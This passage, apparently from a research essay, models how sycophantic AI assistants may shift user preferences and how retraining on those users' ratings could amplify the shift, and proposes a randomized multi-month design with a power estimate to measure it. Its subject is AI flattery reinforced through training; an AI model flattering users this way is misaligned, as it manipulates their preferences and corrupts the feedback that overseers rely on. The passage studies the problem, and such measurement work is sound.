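where P̄ is the average preference of all users. In a trial with no memory and a frozen model, a lasting push of one unit raises preference by 0.4. With memory switched on, the effect settles at 0.4/(1 − 0.4 × 0.3) = 0.45. If the developer gave everyone the push and kept retraining, it would be 0.625. The three-week trial of sycophantic AI resembles the first case and the memory condition of the DeepMind trial resembles the second, although five days may be too short for the effect to settle. No published trial resembles the third. These coefficients are invented, and nobody has estimated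 the real ones.

Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term Measurements*, call for datasets that follow people's conversations with AI over long periods, and for training methods that take long-term changes in users into account. Such datasets would help, but measuring the slow loop also requires someone to retrain a model. A developer could do this in four steps:

1. Randomly assign users to a sycophantic or a neutral assistant for several months.
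2. Give both groups the same neutral assistant for a few weeks, with its memory cleared, and measure their preferences on a fixed set of choices.
3. Train one copy of the model on the ratings that each group gives during those weeks.
4. Compare the two copies on the same prompts.

Without the second step, the developer would be training on ratings from the first few months, and the two copies could differ merely because the groups had rated different replies. If both groups rated the same assistant, their ratings would differ systematically only if the users had changed. The groups might still write different prompts and so receive different replies, so the developer should also have both groups rate an identical set of replies.

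The number of users need not be an obstacle. Suppose 54.6 percent of people in the neutral group preferred a sycophantic reply to a neutral one, and months of flattery raised this to 58 percent. Detecting the difference 80 percent of the time would take about 3,300 people per group, each making one choice. Comparing the retrained models would be harder, because two training runs on identical data can produce slightly different models. The developer would need to train several copies per group to see whether models differed more between groups than between runs on the same data. Outside researchers could try the same design on a smaller scale with a model whose weights they can download.
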